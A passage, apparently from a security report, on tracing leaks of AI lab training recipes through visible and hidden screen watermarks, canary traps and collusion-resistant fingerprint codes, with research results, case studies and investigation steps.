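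Survey results differ on how much the perceived certainty of punishment matters. *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta, 2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. Awareness of monitoring appeared to deter misuse, but the perceived severity of punishment mattered more than its certainty. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed 303 people at a Taiwanese medical center and found that both severity and certainty predicted whether staff intended to comply. Both surveys report correlations with intentions, so neither can establish that monitoring changed what anyone did. A watermark mainly affects the perceived certainty of being identified and doesn't make punishment more severe.

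Marks probably work best against casual photographs. For example, a researcher might photograph an error message to send to a colleague and capture part of the recipe too. A lab could test the effect by introducing marks to one team at a time and counting phone pictures of screens in its internal chat. A drop wouldn't prove that marks deter thieves, but it would mean fewer copies of secrets on personal phones.

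A visible mark may only make a determined insider change methods, as fear of detection allegedly did with the Samsung researcher. If the mark led someone to copy by hand instead of photographing the screen, it would do little to protect the small trick but could make stealing the 50,000-line pipeline impractical.

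## Embedding hidden marks that survive a photograph

A hidden screen watermark serves as a backup for a visible one. It carries the session code in changes to brightness or color that are too small for people to notice, but software can later find them in the engineer's photograph of the recipe. Cheng and colleagues tried eight ordinary watermarks for image files, including three commercial tools, and none worked after they photographed the screen.

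### What a camera does to the picture

Photographing a screen creates a new image instead of preserving every pixel, as copying a file does. Unless the phone is exactly parallel to the screen, perspective turns the rectangle into a quadrilateral that is larger on the nearer side. The camera also resamples the picture on its own grid, so the 1,920 columns of a screen might land on 3,000 columns of the sensor, or on only 1,500 if the photograph includes much of the desk. With only 1,500, a pattern that changes from one screen column to the next can blur into an even gray.

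The two grids also interfere, which produces moiré. Suppose 100 columns of screen pixels fall on 102 columns of the sensor. The grids start aligned, then go out of alignment and back twice, so the photograph shows two broad stripes that weren't on the screen. In general, if the screen's image repeats *f*₁ times per millimeter of sensor and the sensor's grid repeats *f*₂ times, they create a new pattern that repeats |*f*₁ − *f*₂| times per millimeter, and people notice it when the difference is small. Moving the phone back shrinks the screen's image and raises *f*₁, so the stripes change with distance.

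Glare from a lamp reflected in the glass can hide faint differences in that part of the picture. Automatic exposure and white balance shift the brightness and color everywhere. Poor focus and an unsteady hand blur the picture, and the sensor adds noise. The phone then saves the picture as a JPEG, a compressed format that discards faint, fine detail, and a messaging app may shrink and compress it again.

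### Payload, accuracy and visibility

Bit accuracy is the share of a mark's payload that software reads correctly, and random guessing scores 50 percent. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how much the mark changes the picture. For brightness levels from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the average squared change per pixel. A higher PSNR means a fainter mark. At 36 decibels (dB), a typical pixel changes by about four levels, and at 42 dB by about two.

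A lab can't maximize robustness, invisibility and payload together. Suppose it hides the 40-bit session code from the earlier example by making 40 small patches of the screen slightly lighter or darker, one for each bit. If the software has an independent 10 percent chance of misreading each patch, it reads the whole code correctly in 1.5 percent of photographs (0.9⁴⁰). The lab could repeat the code five times and take a majority vote on each bit. The software then gets a bit wrong only if it misreads at least three of the five copies, which happens 0.86 percent of the time.

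| Payload | Copies | Patches | Misread patches | Whole code correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1 | 40 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 40 bits | 5 | 200 | 10% | 71% |
| 40 bits, fainter mark | 5 | 200 | 20% | 9% |
| 40 bits, stronger mark | 5 | 200 | 5% | 95% |
| 20 bits | 9 | 180 | 10% | 98% |

The 20-bit code does best, but it has only about a million possible values, and the lab in the earlier example needed 9 million. A BCH code, a standard type of error-correcting code, is more efficient. It can fit the 40-bit session code into 96 bits and correct up to nine errors anywhere in them.

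Researchers mostly report average bit accuracy, which doesn't show how many photographs an investigator could trace. A 100-bit mark that averages 99 percent might have one wrong bit in every photograph, and error correction would repair them all. Or its bits might be read perfectly in 98 photographs out of 100 and no better than chance in the other two, and error correction couldn't recover the mark from those two.

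### From session code to photograph and back

Most recent designs use neural networks that learn to write and read the mark together. Ge, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *A Screen-Shooting Resilient Document Image Watermarking Scheme using Deep Neural Network*, applied this approach to pages of text. A lab using a system like theirs would go through these steps:

1. Software adds error-correcting bits to the session code.
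2. A network called the encoder spreads the bits over the page, so that each one affects many pixels and a patch of glare can't erase it. In the design by Ge and colleagues, the encoder produces a faint mask carrying 100 bits, and software adds the mask to the page.
3. During training, a distortion layer damages the marked pages at random, and another network, the decoder, tries to read them. Ge and colleagues moved each corner of a 400-pixel-wide page by up to 40 pixels, added noise and blur, changed the contrast, brightness and hue, and imitated JPEG compression. Training penalized changes to the page, with an extra penalty for changes to the letters, as well as errors in the message.
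4. After a leak, an investigator straightens the photograph.
5. The decoder reads the bits, and the error-correcting code repairs what it can.
6. Software checks that the result is a valid code and looks it up in the session log.

To straighten a photograph, software looks for the numbers *a* to *h* that move each point (*x*, *y*) to its proper place:

*x*′ = (*ax* + *by* + *c*) / (*gx* + *hy* + 1)

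*y*′ = (*dx* + *ey* + *f*) / (*gx* + *hy* + 1)

Each corner of the screen supplies two equations, so four corners are enough to find all eight numbers. If a close-up shows no corners, the software has to use something else, such as the lines of text.

The final check catches more misreadings when the lab leaves more of the possible codes unused. A misread 40-bit code would rarely match a real session. A ten-bit mark has only 1,024 possible codes, so in a lab with 1,000 employees, nearly every misreading would match an employee.

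### Why white pages are difficult

A change of four brightness levels is invisible among the leaves in a photograph of a forest, but it can show up as a gray smudge on a white page. A white page or a dark editor theme also leaves less room for changes, because white pixels at level 255 can only get darker and black pixels can only get brighter. PSNR averages the change over the whole image regardless of what surrounds each pixel, so two images with the same PSNR can look very different.

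Text also makes decoding harder, because some methods designed for photographs locate the mark by finding distinctive points in the image, and these points are weaker on a plain page. Ge and colleagues tested several methods on the same English documents, photographing them from 15 to 95 centimeters away.

| Method | PSNR | Bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 method for photographs | 35.4 dB | 55–69% |
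| StegaStamp, a 2020 neural method for printed photographs | 22.0 dB | 96–99.6% |
| Ge and colleagues, standard version | 34.1 dB | 98–99.98% |
| Ge and colleagues, fainter version | 43.7 dB | 94–98.5% |

The 2018 method's mark was faint, but reading it was not much better than guessing. StegaStamp survived being photographed by changing a typical pixel by about 20 levels, which is easy to see on white. Even the standard version of the researchers' own mark left clear traces. To make it fainter, they trained the networks with a mark five times as strong as the one they displayed. This cut the typical change from about five levels to less than two, but also reduced accuracy. At the worst distance tested, accuracy was 94.3 percent, and the BCH code described above would fail on about one photograph in 20 at that rate, even if the errors were independent.

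### Using the layout of the page

*Screen watermarking for data theft investigation and attribution* (Gugelmann, Sommer and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier approach that hides simple symbols in documents by slightly changing the screen's brightness. Cameras detect such changes better than people do, and participants in a user study didn't notice the marks. The method includes strong error correction for cropped and compressed pictures, so that an organization could work out where and when a leak happened.

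In *Document Marking System for Leak Investigations*, Obydenkov, Yakushev and colleagues (2021) disagreed about how visible the 2018 marks are, describing them as circular areas that stand out on a single-color background. They put their marks only in the gaps between lines of text. Their software draws a partly transparent window over the screen, with slightly lighter and darker rectangles in each gap to represent 0s and 1s, and updates the rectangles as windows move. Each gap holds 16 bits, so the two gaps between three lines of text hold the full 32-bit mark. The investigator doesn't need the original document to read it.

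The 32 bits come from a one-way function of the user's account and workstation, so the mark identifies both. It doesn't contain a date, but a server records when each mark was on display. Obydenkov and colleagues recovered the mark from photographs taken at 30 centimeters and at 50 to 100 centimeters, but recovered only part of it at 40 centimeters. They also recovered it at angles up to 45 degrees and after JPEG compression down to a very low quality setting of 15. They don't report a success rate for screen photographs, which makes their system hard to compare with the neural ones.

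The marks may also work less well on code than on prose. Code has many short or blank lines, and a rectangle beside a short line has only empty background around it.

The moiré marks of Cheng and colleagues, which recovered the right identity 96 percent of the time, use the camera's interference rather than resist it. In flat areas near the text, their software, mID, draws columns one pixel wide that alternate between slightly lighter and slightly darker. The reader's eye blends the columns into the background, but the camera's grid turns them into stripes. Stronger stripes, produced by more contrast between the columns, stand for a 1, and weaker stripes stand for a 0. The software adjusts the brightness of the two patterns so that they look the same on the screen.

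The mark has ten identifying bits and four fixed bits that help the decoder tell strong stripes from weak ones. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 devices or accounts, which is too few for session codes. Because moiré depends on distance, mID works best when the phone is about 60 to 80 centimeters away and within 20 degrees of straight on. Cheng and colleagues argue that this range covers most leaks, since an upright phone has to be roughly that far away to fit a 24-inch monitor in the frame. But by the same calculation, one of their phones could fit the monitor in the frame from about 42 centimeters if held sideways, and someone photographing only one paragraph could get even closer. A lab would therefore need another mark for close-ups.

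They also ran one of the more realistic tests in this field, in which 34 volunteers read a marked page for five minutes and then rated how abnormal the display seemed. The average rating was 1.15 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.12 for an unmarked page. Each volunteer then took five photographs of the page, imagining they were leaking it to a competitor. Decoding accuracy was about 95 percent, close to the result with a tripod.

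### Marking the whole screen

Ge and colleagues' encoder has to process each page before marking it, which is awkward when someone is scrolling through code. *ScreenMark* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a pattern that doesn't depend on what is on the screen. A transparent window lays the pattern over everything at about 2 percent opacity and stays in place while the content underneath changes. The pattern carries 100 bits and has a PSNR of about 41 to 42 dB.

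That would suit a lab that wants to mark an editor, a browser and a slide deck with one program. But ScreenMark mainly addresses software screenshots. It tested real use by capturing marked screens with four screenshot tools, cropping the images to 400 by 400 pixels and saving them as JPEGs. Bit accuracy stayed above 94 percent. The tests didn't include perspective distortion, moiré or glare, so they don't show that the mark would survive a phone camera. A lab that already blocks screenshots would benefit less from ScreenMark than the accuracy suggests.

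### Marks that can't identify the viewer

*NiMark* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the trade-off between visibility and robustness by leaving the image unchanged, so it doesn't give different viewers the different pixels that an insider investigation requires. The software combines features of the image with a 1,024-bit message to produce a separate verification key. The owner can later recover the message using the key and a photograph of the image. The method performed well with three displays and three phones, and in the standard test at 30 centimeters only 0.46 percent of the bits were wrong. When the researchers paired a key with the wrong image, about half the bits were wrong, as they should be.

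This method can help show that a photograph depicts a particular registered image, but it can't trace an insider, however accurate it is, because everyone who opened the image saw exactly the same thing. A lab could create a separate key for each employee, but all the keys would work equally well with the leaked photograph.

CoMSMark, which Chen, Liao and colleagues describe in *Collusion-Resistant Image-Agnostic Watermarking for Multi-Screen Shooting* (2026), distinguishes between screens. It combines a 100-bit ownership message with one of 128 screen identities, and the pattern doesn't depend on the image underneath. The company still needs its own log to link a screen to the person who was using it. The 128 identities would be enough for a small team with assigned machines but not for a company with 1,000 employees.

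CoMSMark is designed mainly to resist attackers who compare several marked screens. If the marks have a lot in common, attackers can find the shared part and use it to weaken a mark or forge one on another picture. Chen and colleagues therefore trained their encoder to make the patterns on different screens less alike. In tests that combined photographs of up to 100 screens, CoMSMark's bit accuracy stayed at about 90 percent, while that of two older systems mostly fell close to 50 percent. When the researchers tried to forge the mark of PIMoG, another neural method, its decoder accepted 99.3 percent of the forged bits. CoMSMark's decoder accepted 53 to 56 percent, little better than chance.

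Ninety percent bit accuracy may not be enough to trace a leak, because with one bit in ten wrong, the BCH code described earlier would recover the session code only about half the time. The tests also used the same ownership message on every screen. A lab that put a different session code in each message would need to repeat the resistance tests. Forgery may matter more to the lab than removal, because a forged mark could lead to a false accusation.

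| Design | Payload | Test conditions | Result | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 10 bits | 5 displays, 6 phones, 60–80 cm, within 20° | 96% of identities correct | Device or account |
| Obydenkov and colleagues | 32 bits | 30 cm and 50–100 cm, up to 45° | Recovered, no rate given | Account and workstation |
| Ge and colleagues | 100 bits | 5 displays, 5 phones, 15–95 cm, up to 65° | At least 97% of bits | A viewer, if each session gets its own code |
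| Liang and colleagues | 100 bits | Software screenshots | Over 94% of bits | A viewer, if each session gets its own code |
| Wu and colleagues | 1,024 bits in a separate key | 3 displays, 3 phones, 30–60 cm, up to 60° | 99.5% of bits at 30 cm | The image's owner, not the viewer |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 bits and 128 screen identities | 20–40 cm, 20–40° | Over 99% of bits | A screen |

### What laboratory accuracy leaves open

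The same system can perform differently in different laboratories. At 30 centimeters, StegaStamp misread 0.14 percent of the bits in tests by Chen and colleagues but 1.13 percent in tests by Wu and colleagues. For PIMoG, the error rates were 1.6 and 6.9 percent. The two groups used different phones and screens, and probably configured the systems differently. An error rate several times higher than a vendor's figure would therefore not be surprising.

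Testing more devices helps, but small samples make the devices hard to compare. Cheng and colleagues got the wrong identity in 2 percent of photographs from their best phones and 8 percent from their worst. With 50 photographs per phone, that's one failure compared with four, which could easily be chance. Ge and colleagues found at least 97 percent bit accuracy for all 25 combinations of display and phone, but only from straight in front at 40 centimeters. Newer phones also process pictures more heavily. Cheng and colleagues found no phone with a moiré filter in 2021, and a lab relying on moiré should check whether the phones its staff carry now have one.

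Messaging apps add further variation by reducing a photograph's width, typically to between 30 and 80 percent of the original, according to Cheng and colleagues. The standard mID mark still worked at 60 percent, but accuracy fell sharply at 50 percent. Making each bit twice as wide let the mark survive a reduction to 30 percent, but took up more space on the screen. Sending the picture as a file avoided the problem, because the app didn't shrink it.

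Whether a mark survives cropping depends on how much of the page it needs. A 400 by 400 pixel mark, the size that Ge and colleagues tested, can't fit in the 400-character crop of 600 by 300 pixels from the earlier example. If the lab repeated the mark edge to edge, a crop would need to be about 800 by 800 pixels, enough for nearly 1,500 characters, to be certain to contain a complete copy, unless the decoder could combine parts of neighboring copies. Some newer systems, including FPSMark and RoPaSS, both from 2025, deal specifically with partial photographs. The marks between lines need only three lines of text, but a narrow crop might cut off the ends of all three.

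### An acceptance test for buyers

A lab can learn more from a few days of testing with its own photographs than from a vendor's accuracy figure. Before the test starts, it should write down what results it would accept.

1. Display dummy documents that resemble the lab's real ones, including a white page, a dark code editor, a slide and a mostly empty terminal window.
2. Ask staff to photograph them by hand with their own phones, without telling the vendor which models they have. Include both phone orientations, close-ups, angled shots and different lighting.
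3. Keep each original, then make copies by sending it through common messaging apps and cropping it to the smallest useful size.
4. Mix in photographs of unmarked screens, and give everything to the vendor without the originals or the correct answers.
5. Have someone else decide which photographs are legible enough to leak the document, and score only those.
6. Count how often the vendor returns the right identity, the wrong identity or none. Don't accept average bit accuracy as a substitute.

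Suppose that, of 500 legible marked photographs, the vendor traces 430 (86 percent) to the right session, can't read the mark in 68 and names the wrong session for two. The two wrong answers matter more than the 68 failures because they could direct an investigation at innocent people. The vendor should explain these two errors and, if necessary, raise the confidence its decoder requires before it gives an answer.

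If the vendor also finds no identity in 300 unmarked photographs, the lab can be about 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1 percent. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 unmarked photographs with no false alarms. The lab could run those through the decoder automatically, since nobody has to judge whether they are legible.

To test visibility, the lab can show each person 20 pairs of screens and ask which one has the mark. Someone who can't see it would get about ten right and have only a 2 percent chance of getting 15 or more. The lab should look at individual scores as well as the average, because a few people may see a mark that everyone else misses. As with displays that spoil photographs, people should try the marked screen for full working days.

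The tests for missing marks described earlier are even more important here because nobody at the desk would notice if a hidden mark disappeared. Any change to the operating system, the graphics driver or the editor's colors is a reason to repeat a small version of the tests.

### Choosing between hidden and visible marks

| | Visible mark | Hidden mark |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Reminds people that the screen identifies them | Only if the lab tells them about it |
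| Reading it after a leak | Anyone can, if it's legible | Needs the right decoder |
| Effect on work | Can cover letters and numbers | Should be slight, but may show on plain backgrounds |
| Editing | The editor can see what to remove | The editor may not know it's there |
| Privacy | May show an employee's name to outsiders | Reveals little without the decoder and log |
| Noticing a failure | Users may report a missing mark | Needs automatic checks |

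A lab that can use only one kind of mark should usually choose a visible session code. Several desktop products already include visible marks, and an investigator can judge a blurred letter by eye without relying on a neural network. A hidden mark is most useful as a second source of evidence for a few important documents, particularly if someone might crop or edit out the visible mark.

A retyped copy carries neither kind of mark, but a competitor can still use a training recipe from it. Obydenkov and colleagues suggest that such a copy may be worth little without the original's stamp or signature, and that may be true of an official letter.

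## Varying the content so that retyped copies can be traced

The screen's watermarks are lost when the engineer retypes the training recipe, writes it out by hand or explains it to someone, so a canary trap puts the mark in the content instead. To set one up, someone picks places in the document where two versions would work equally well, such as "start with" and "begin with". When a reader opens the document, software chooses the version for each place according to a code assigned to her account and records the code.

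### What can differ between versions

Spacing is the easiest thing to vary. Elon Musk has said that Tesla caught a leaker in 2008 by sending each person the same email with a different pattern of single and double spaces between sentences. The Intercept (2022) points out that nine sentences allow 512 patterns, enough for Tesla, which then had fewer than 400 employees. Letter shapes can also carry a mark. *Detecting Data Leakage from Hard Copy Documents* (2018) describes a method that hides data by altering the pixels of certain characters and recovers it from a printed or photocopied page.

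Punctuation can also carry a mark. The lyrics website Genius (2019) told Congress that it had embedded a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in some lyrics, which spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and had found the pattern in Google's search results. The pattern identified the website as the source, not a particular reader, but a lab could give each reader a different pattern. Retyping the text on an ordinary keyboard would probably remove the pattern, along with any spacing or font marks.

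Differences in wording and in the order of items survive retyping if the person copies word for word. A list of seven items whose order doesn't matter can be arranged in 5,040 ways, enough to distinguish that many copies. Versions can also differ in facts, such as a date, a name or a setting.

| What differs | Retyped word for word | Paraphrased by a language model | Recalled the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
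| Spacing, fonts, apostrophes | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Wording | Survives | Mostly lost | Lost, except for a striking phrase |
| Order of items | Survives | May survive | Mostly lost |
| Facts and numbers | Survives | Often survives | Survives if memorable |

There don't seem to be any published tests of how well canary traps survive paraphrase or recall, so the last two columns are estimates. A language model that rewrites the recipe can replace nearly every phrase, but it will probably keep the settings, because the recipe is of little use without them. Someone working from memory is less exact, and might remember "about 2,000" warm-up steps whether her copy said 2,000 or 2,010. A rival might then adjust the number after its own experiments, which would remove whatever was left of the mark.

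Marks are most likely to survive retyping when they are in the details that matter most to the work, but those details are also the most harmful to falsify.

A lab can replace these estimates with measurements. It could have a language model paraphrase 100 marked dummy documents, then ask someone who doesn't know the codes to decide which version of each choice the original document used. Guessing would get half of them right, so a score near 50 percent means the mark is gone. The lab could run the same test on what colleagues write from memory a day after reading a document.

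### How many choices a lab needs

Ten two-way choices give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, enough to distinguish 1,000 readers if the whole text leaks. A leaked fragment with only four of the choices divides the readers into 16 groups and leaves about 64 candidates. To identify one reader from any single page, the lab would need at least ten choices on every page.

Ten choices is also a bare minimum. As with a ten-bit hidden mark, a single error, such as a phrase changed by accident in retyping, would probably make the copy match a colleague's version instead of the leaker's. With 20 choices there are about a million patterns. If the lab assigns them at random, the chance that any of the other 999 readers has the same pattern as the leaker is about 0.1 percent.

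A 300-line recipe with some explanatory text could easily have 20 such places. The small learning-step trick, described in 400 characters, might have two or three.

### When readers pool their copies

These numbers assume that one person leaks one copy. Suppose two of the 1,000 readers compare copies that carry ten choices. Their versions differ in about five places, and by mixing them they can produce 2⁵ = 32 versions. Two of these are their own, and nearly all of the other 30 match versions given to innocent colleagues.

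Collusion-resistant codes assign the choices so that a mixed copy still points to someone who helped make it. *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a small example of an early design, the Boneh-Shaw code, with four readers and nine choices in three blocks:

| Reader | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
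| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

Investigators look for the first block in the leaked copy that is mostly 1s and accuse the reader with that number. If no block is mostly 1s, they accuse reader 4. Suppose readers 2 and 3 pool their copies. Their copies differ only in block 2, so block 1 stays all 0s and block 3 stays all 1s. Whatever mixture they choose for block 2, the investigators will accuse one of them.

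But readers 1 and 3 could frame reader 2 by using 0s throughout block 1 and 1s throughout block 2. To prevent this, the lab has to make the blocks much longer and scatter the choices through the document in a secret order, so that those two readers can't tell which choices belong to which block.

Gábor Tardos published a shorter code in 2003. For each place in the document, software picks a secret probability and gives each reader version 1 with that probability. After a leak, it scores every reader against the leaked copy. Matching on a version that few readers received raises the score a lot, matching on a common one raises it a little, and mismatches lower it. Investigators accuse anyone whose score passes a threshold. The number of places, *m*, is

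*m* = 100*c*²⌈ln(*n*/ε)⌉

where *n* is the number of readers, *c* is the largest number of colluders the code has to withstand, and ε is the acceptable chance of accusing any innocent reader. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For 1,000 readers, two colluders and a 0.1 percent chance of a false accusation, *n*/ε is one million, and its logarithm is 13.8, which rounds up to 14. The code needs 100 × 4 × 14 = 5,600 places. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) gives the formula without the rounding, which makes 5,526.

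The code can also fail to catch anyone. *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes* (2009) gives an upper bound of ε^(*c*/4) on the probability of this, or about 3 percent here.

A mixed copy resembles each colluder's own copy less as the group grows. A colluder's expected score is proportional to *m*/*c*, while the random variation in innocent readers' scores grows only with the square root of *m*, so *m* has to grow with *c*² to keep colluders distinguishable from innocent readers. With three colluders instead of two, the lab needs 12,600 places. Cutting the number of readers helps much less, since even a compartment of eight needs 3,600 places against two colluders.

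Later researchers shortened the code considerably:

- A tighter proof replaced the 100 in the formula with 85, for about 4,700 places.
- Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, found that a code about five times shorter than the original achieves typical error rates, if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. That would be around 1,100 places.
- Amiri and Tardos approached the theoretical minimum of 2 ln(2) *c*² ln(*n*/ε), which is about 72 times shorter than the original, but only for large groups of colluders and with heavy computation.
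- Nuida (2010), in *Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates*, mentions codes for exactly two colluders that are shorter still.

The original code would need about 19 choices per line in the 300-line recipe, and the version with 1,100 places would need nearly four. Neither is realistic for text that people have to read and use. The codes suit films and large data collections much better.

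They also depend on the marking assumption, which is that colluders change only the places where their copies differ. This is fairly reasonable for a film, because viewers can't see where the marks are. With a recipe, people can reword any sentence, including those that are identical in both copies.

A simpler option for a small compartment of, say, eight readers is to give each reader a different made-up ticket number in the same place. Two readers who compared copies would notice the difference. If they kept either number in a retyped copy, it would identify one of them, but they might leave it out. This approach therefore works best against people who don't compare copies or don't think the number matters.

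### An election agency and a libel case

Elections Alberta, the election agency of the Canadian province, runs one of the better-documented canary traps by adding fake names to every copy of its voter list. In April 2026 the names and addresses of nearly three million Alberta voters appeared in an online database run by the Centurion Project, a group that supports the province's independence. According to Global News, investigators checked the database after an anonymous tip and matched its fake names to the copy that the agency had given the Republican Party of Alberta in 2025.

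Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) dates the tip to April 27, and the agency had a court injunction by April 30. But its lawyer told the judge he didn't know whether someone in the party had handed over the list or somebody had picked it up from a desk. The Centurion Project said a third party had supplied its data. The investigation was still open in late November, according to Global News' *Alberta proposes new limits, penalties for provincial voter list after privacy breach* (2026).

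The fake names quickly identified the copy, but not the person who passed it on. According to Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026), staff now also check incoming petitions for the same names, which could reveal whether someone used the list to fill in signatures.

The second example used planted facts and a much smaller audience. Coleen Rooney, a British media personality, suspected someone was leaking posts from her private Instagram account to a newspaper. She posted fake stories and limited who could see them, according to 5RB's *Rebekah Vardy v Coleen Rooney*, a case note from a London barristers' chambers. In 2019 she publicly accused Rebekah Vardy, who sued her for libel and lost.

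*Rebekah Vardy -v- Coleen Rooney* (2022), a summary of the judgment from the Judiciary of England and Wales, shows that the court needed messages and witnesses as well as the trap to find the accusation substantially true. The judge thought an associate of Vardy's had probably passed the information to the newspaper, with Vardy's knowledge and active involvement. She also criticized Rooney for not giving Vardy a chance to respond before publishing the accusation.

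Tesla's experience is less encouraging. Musk's story of catching a leaker through spacing is poor evidence that spacing marks work, because it conflicts with a 2015 biography, in which he found the leaker through printer logs, and with press reports that investigators used fingerprints from a printout. The Intercept recounts that Musk reportedly tried again in 2009 with small differences in wording, such as "I am" and "I'm". Tesla's general counsel then forwarded his own copy to the whole company. Staff could compare it with theirs, and a leak of the forwarded copy would have pointed to him.

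### Planting altered recipes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list canary traps in ISL4 under deliberate misinformation. They suggest planting unique variants of sensitive insights, such as slightly altered training recipes, parameter settings or internal documents, and watching for them outside authorized channels. A variant could identify a user, group or compartment. The two-sentence entry doesn't cover how the alterations might affect the research.

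The most obvious risk is that someone uses a planted change in a real experiment. If the change makes a $1 billion training run 1 percent less efficient, it wastes $10 million. Planted changes could also make the results of small experiments misleading. Suppose an engineer tests an idea that improves efficiency by 2 percent, but her recipe contains a planted change that lowers it by 2 percent. If she compares her result with a colleague's unaltered run, she will see no gain, and the lab may drop a good idea without learning why it seemed to fail.

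Researchers also need their documents to match. They paste settings into chat, review each other's code and ask AI assistants that may have read someone else's version. A shared code repository has one official copy of each file, and standard tools highlight any difference from it. Even without such tools, two people who compared their copies would almost certainly find differences, because with ten random two-way choices, only one pair in 1,024 would have identical versions.

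Once people notice the variations, some will assume that any odd number is a trap. Others will report odd numbers as errors, and a well-meaning colleague may correct them in every copy. The worst outcome for the lab might be that researchers check every setting with a friend before using it, which would spread the recipe to more places.

### Safer places to vary

A lab can avoid most of the harm from varying the content by not changing any value the work depends on. It can instead vary the wording of the introduction, the order of unrelated items, and the comments in code, none of which changes what a program does. The lab can use these differences to trace a retyped copy, but probably not a paraphrase.

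The lab could make a mark more likely to survive paraphrase by borrowing the election agency's method and inventing a detail nobody needs, such as the name of a reviewer or the date of a meeting. It shouldn't invent a failed experiment, because someone might then avoid a method that works. It also shouldn't put a real colleague's name in a false statement.

Large data collections are even easier to mark, because a few invented records among millions would hardly affect training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues separately recommend unique markers for each user's or team's copy of critical data at ISL4. But such collections are too large to leave through the analog hole, so these markers mainly help trace ordinary file theft.

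If the lab varies a technical value, it should keep the true value in the configuration the training software loads and change it only in a description that nobody uses to start a run. Someone could still reason from the wrong number, so at least two people should know every alteration and check the relevant documents before an expensive experiment.

Giving each team its own version avoids some of the problems caused by mismatched copies, because the people who work together most closely see the same text. But a leaked copy then identifies only the team, so if 60 readers belong to six teams of ten, ten people remain possible sources.

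A lab can also create whole documents that no one works from. Dartmouth's *Cybersecurity Researchers Build a Better ‘Canary Trap’* (2021) describes WE-FORGE, a system that uses AI to generate plausible but incorrect technical documents to conceal real ones, such as drug designs. A lab could put a different decoy in each compartment. This might expose an intruder who copies everything, or an insider who browses files unrelated to her job, but it wouldn't catch an engineer who copies the recipe she uses every day. The lab also has to keep decoys out of search results and AI assistants, or its own staff may follow them.

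A lab that already suspects a recurring leak can use far fewer alterations. It could give one harmless invented detail to half of the 60 suspects and a different one to the other half, see which appears in the leaked text, and then split the remaining suspects the same way. If a single leaker keeps passing on the details and the lab sees the leaked text each time, six rounds are enough to identify that person, because six halvings can distinguish up to 64 people.

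## Investigating a leaked image

Suppose a photograph of a lab's training recipe appears on a public forum. The lab has 5,000 computer users. The picture is crooked and slightly blurred, and it shows about 40 lines of text, with part of a session code across one corner.

### From the forum to the interview

The lab's investigators would work in roughly this order:

1. Preserve the earliest copy. They download the image file itself instead of taking a screenshot of the forum page, record its cryptographic hash so they can later show that nobody altered it, and work only on duplicates. They also stop any automatic deletion of session logs and door records, because a session code leads nowhere without the log.
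2. Record where it came from. They note who found it and when, which account posted it, and whether a sharper copy exists elsewhere, since each repost may shrink or compress the picture.
3. Straighten and enhance it. They write down every setting so that someone else can repeat the work. They don't use AI sharpening tools to read characters, because such tools can fill in a plausible letter that wasn't there.
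4. Read any mark. Two people read a visible code separately, before either has seen a list of suspects, and both are free to call a character illegible.
5. Compare the text with document versions and access logs. If one setting in the picture dates from Tuesday morning and another changed on Thursday afternoon, the page was current between those times. The investigators list everyone who opened that version, including people who saw it in slides, chat or an AI assistant's answer. They also check that the page is genuine.
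6. Narrow the time. A clock on the screen helps, and so do open tabs and unread message counts. The image file may contain a timestamp, but people can edit it.
7. Seek independent evidence, such as door and sign-in records, that would probably look different if the suspect weren't responsible.
8. Hear the employee before deciding anything.

The investigation of Reality Winner, a US intelligence contractor, shows how much the later steps can contribute. *How the Feds Nabbed Suspected NSA Leaker Reality Winner* (Hackett, 2017) recounts that the Justice Department announced her arrest in June 2017, less than an hour after The Intercept published a report on Russian hacking. According to the FBI's affidavit, the news site had shown the government a copy of the leaked document beforehand, and creases in it suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out. Six people had printed it, and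 only Winner had emailed with the site from her work computer. The emails apparently concerned a podcast, but she admitted the leak when agents questioned her. Outside researchers later noticed that the published pages contained faint yellow dots encoding the printer's serial number and the time of printing. The affidavit doesn't mention the dots, so they may have played no part in catching her, although many people credit them.

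An interview can also clear someone. A Nanjing engineer's employer dismissed him in February 2025 over a dozen or so silent surveillance clips and gave him an hour to leave. He had explanations that the clips didn't show, according to *员工迟开电脑8分钟、和同事说话4分钟* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. For example, he left his desk four minutes early because he worked on the fourth floor and had to clock out on the first. The appeal court found the dismissal unlawful and awarded him 108,000 yuan, about $16,000.

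Two Beijing cases show how an employer's evidence can fail. *员工用AI辅助办公被辞退* (胡, 2026), in China Youth Daily, reports that an insurer dismissed a legal employee for uploading a table of audit problems to an outside AI tool. The court ordered the company to keep employing her because it hadn't shown that the table was core confidential information or that anything had leaked. The court also wouldn't presume a serious breach just because AI platforms retain data. *职场“软监控”引担忧* (2026), in Workers' Daily, describes a company that recovered an employee's deleted private messages without his consent, which the court refused to consider. Neither case involved a watermark, and courts in other countries may decide differently. But an employer that dismisses someone over a partly legible code and an access record would face similar questions about proof.

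### How many innocent people match

If only two of the session code's eight characters are legible, about one code in 1,000 fits them by chance. If each of the 5,000 users had one session open at the relevant time, investigators should expect five innocent people to match. If the source matches too, each of the six people has a one-in-six chance of being the source.

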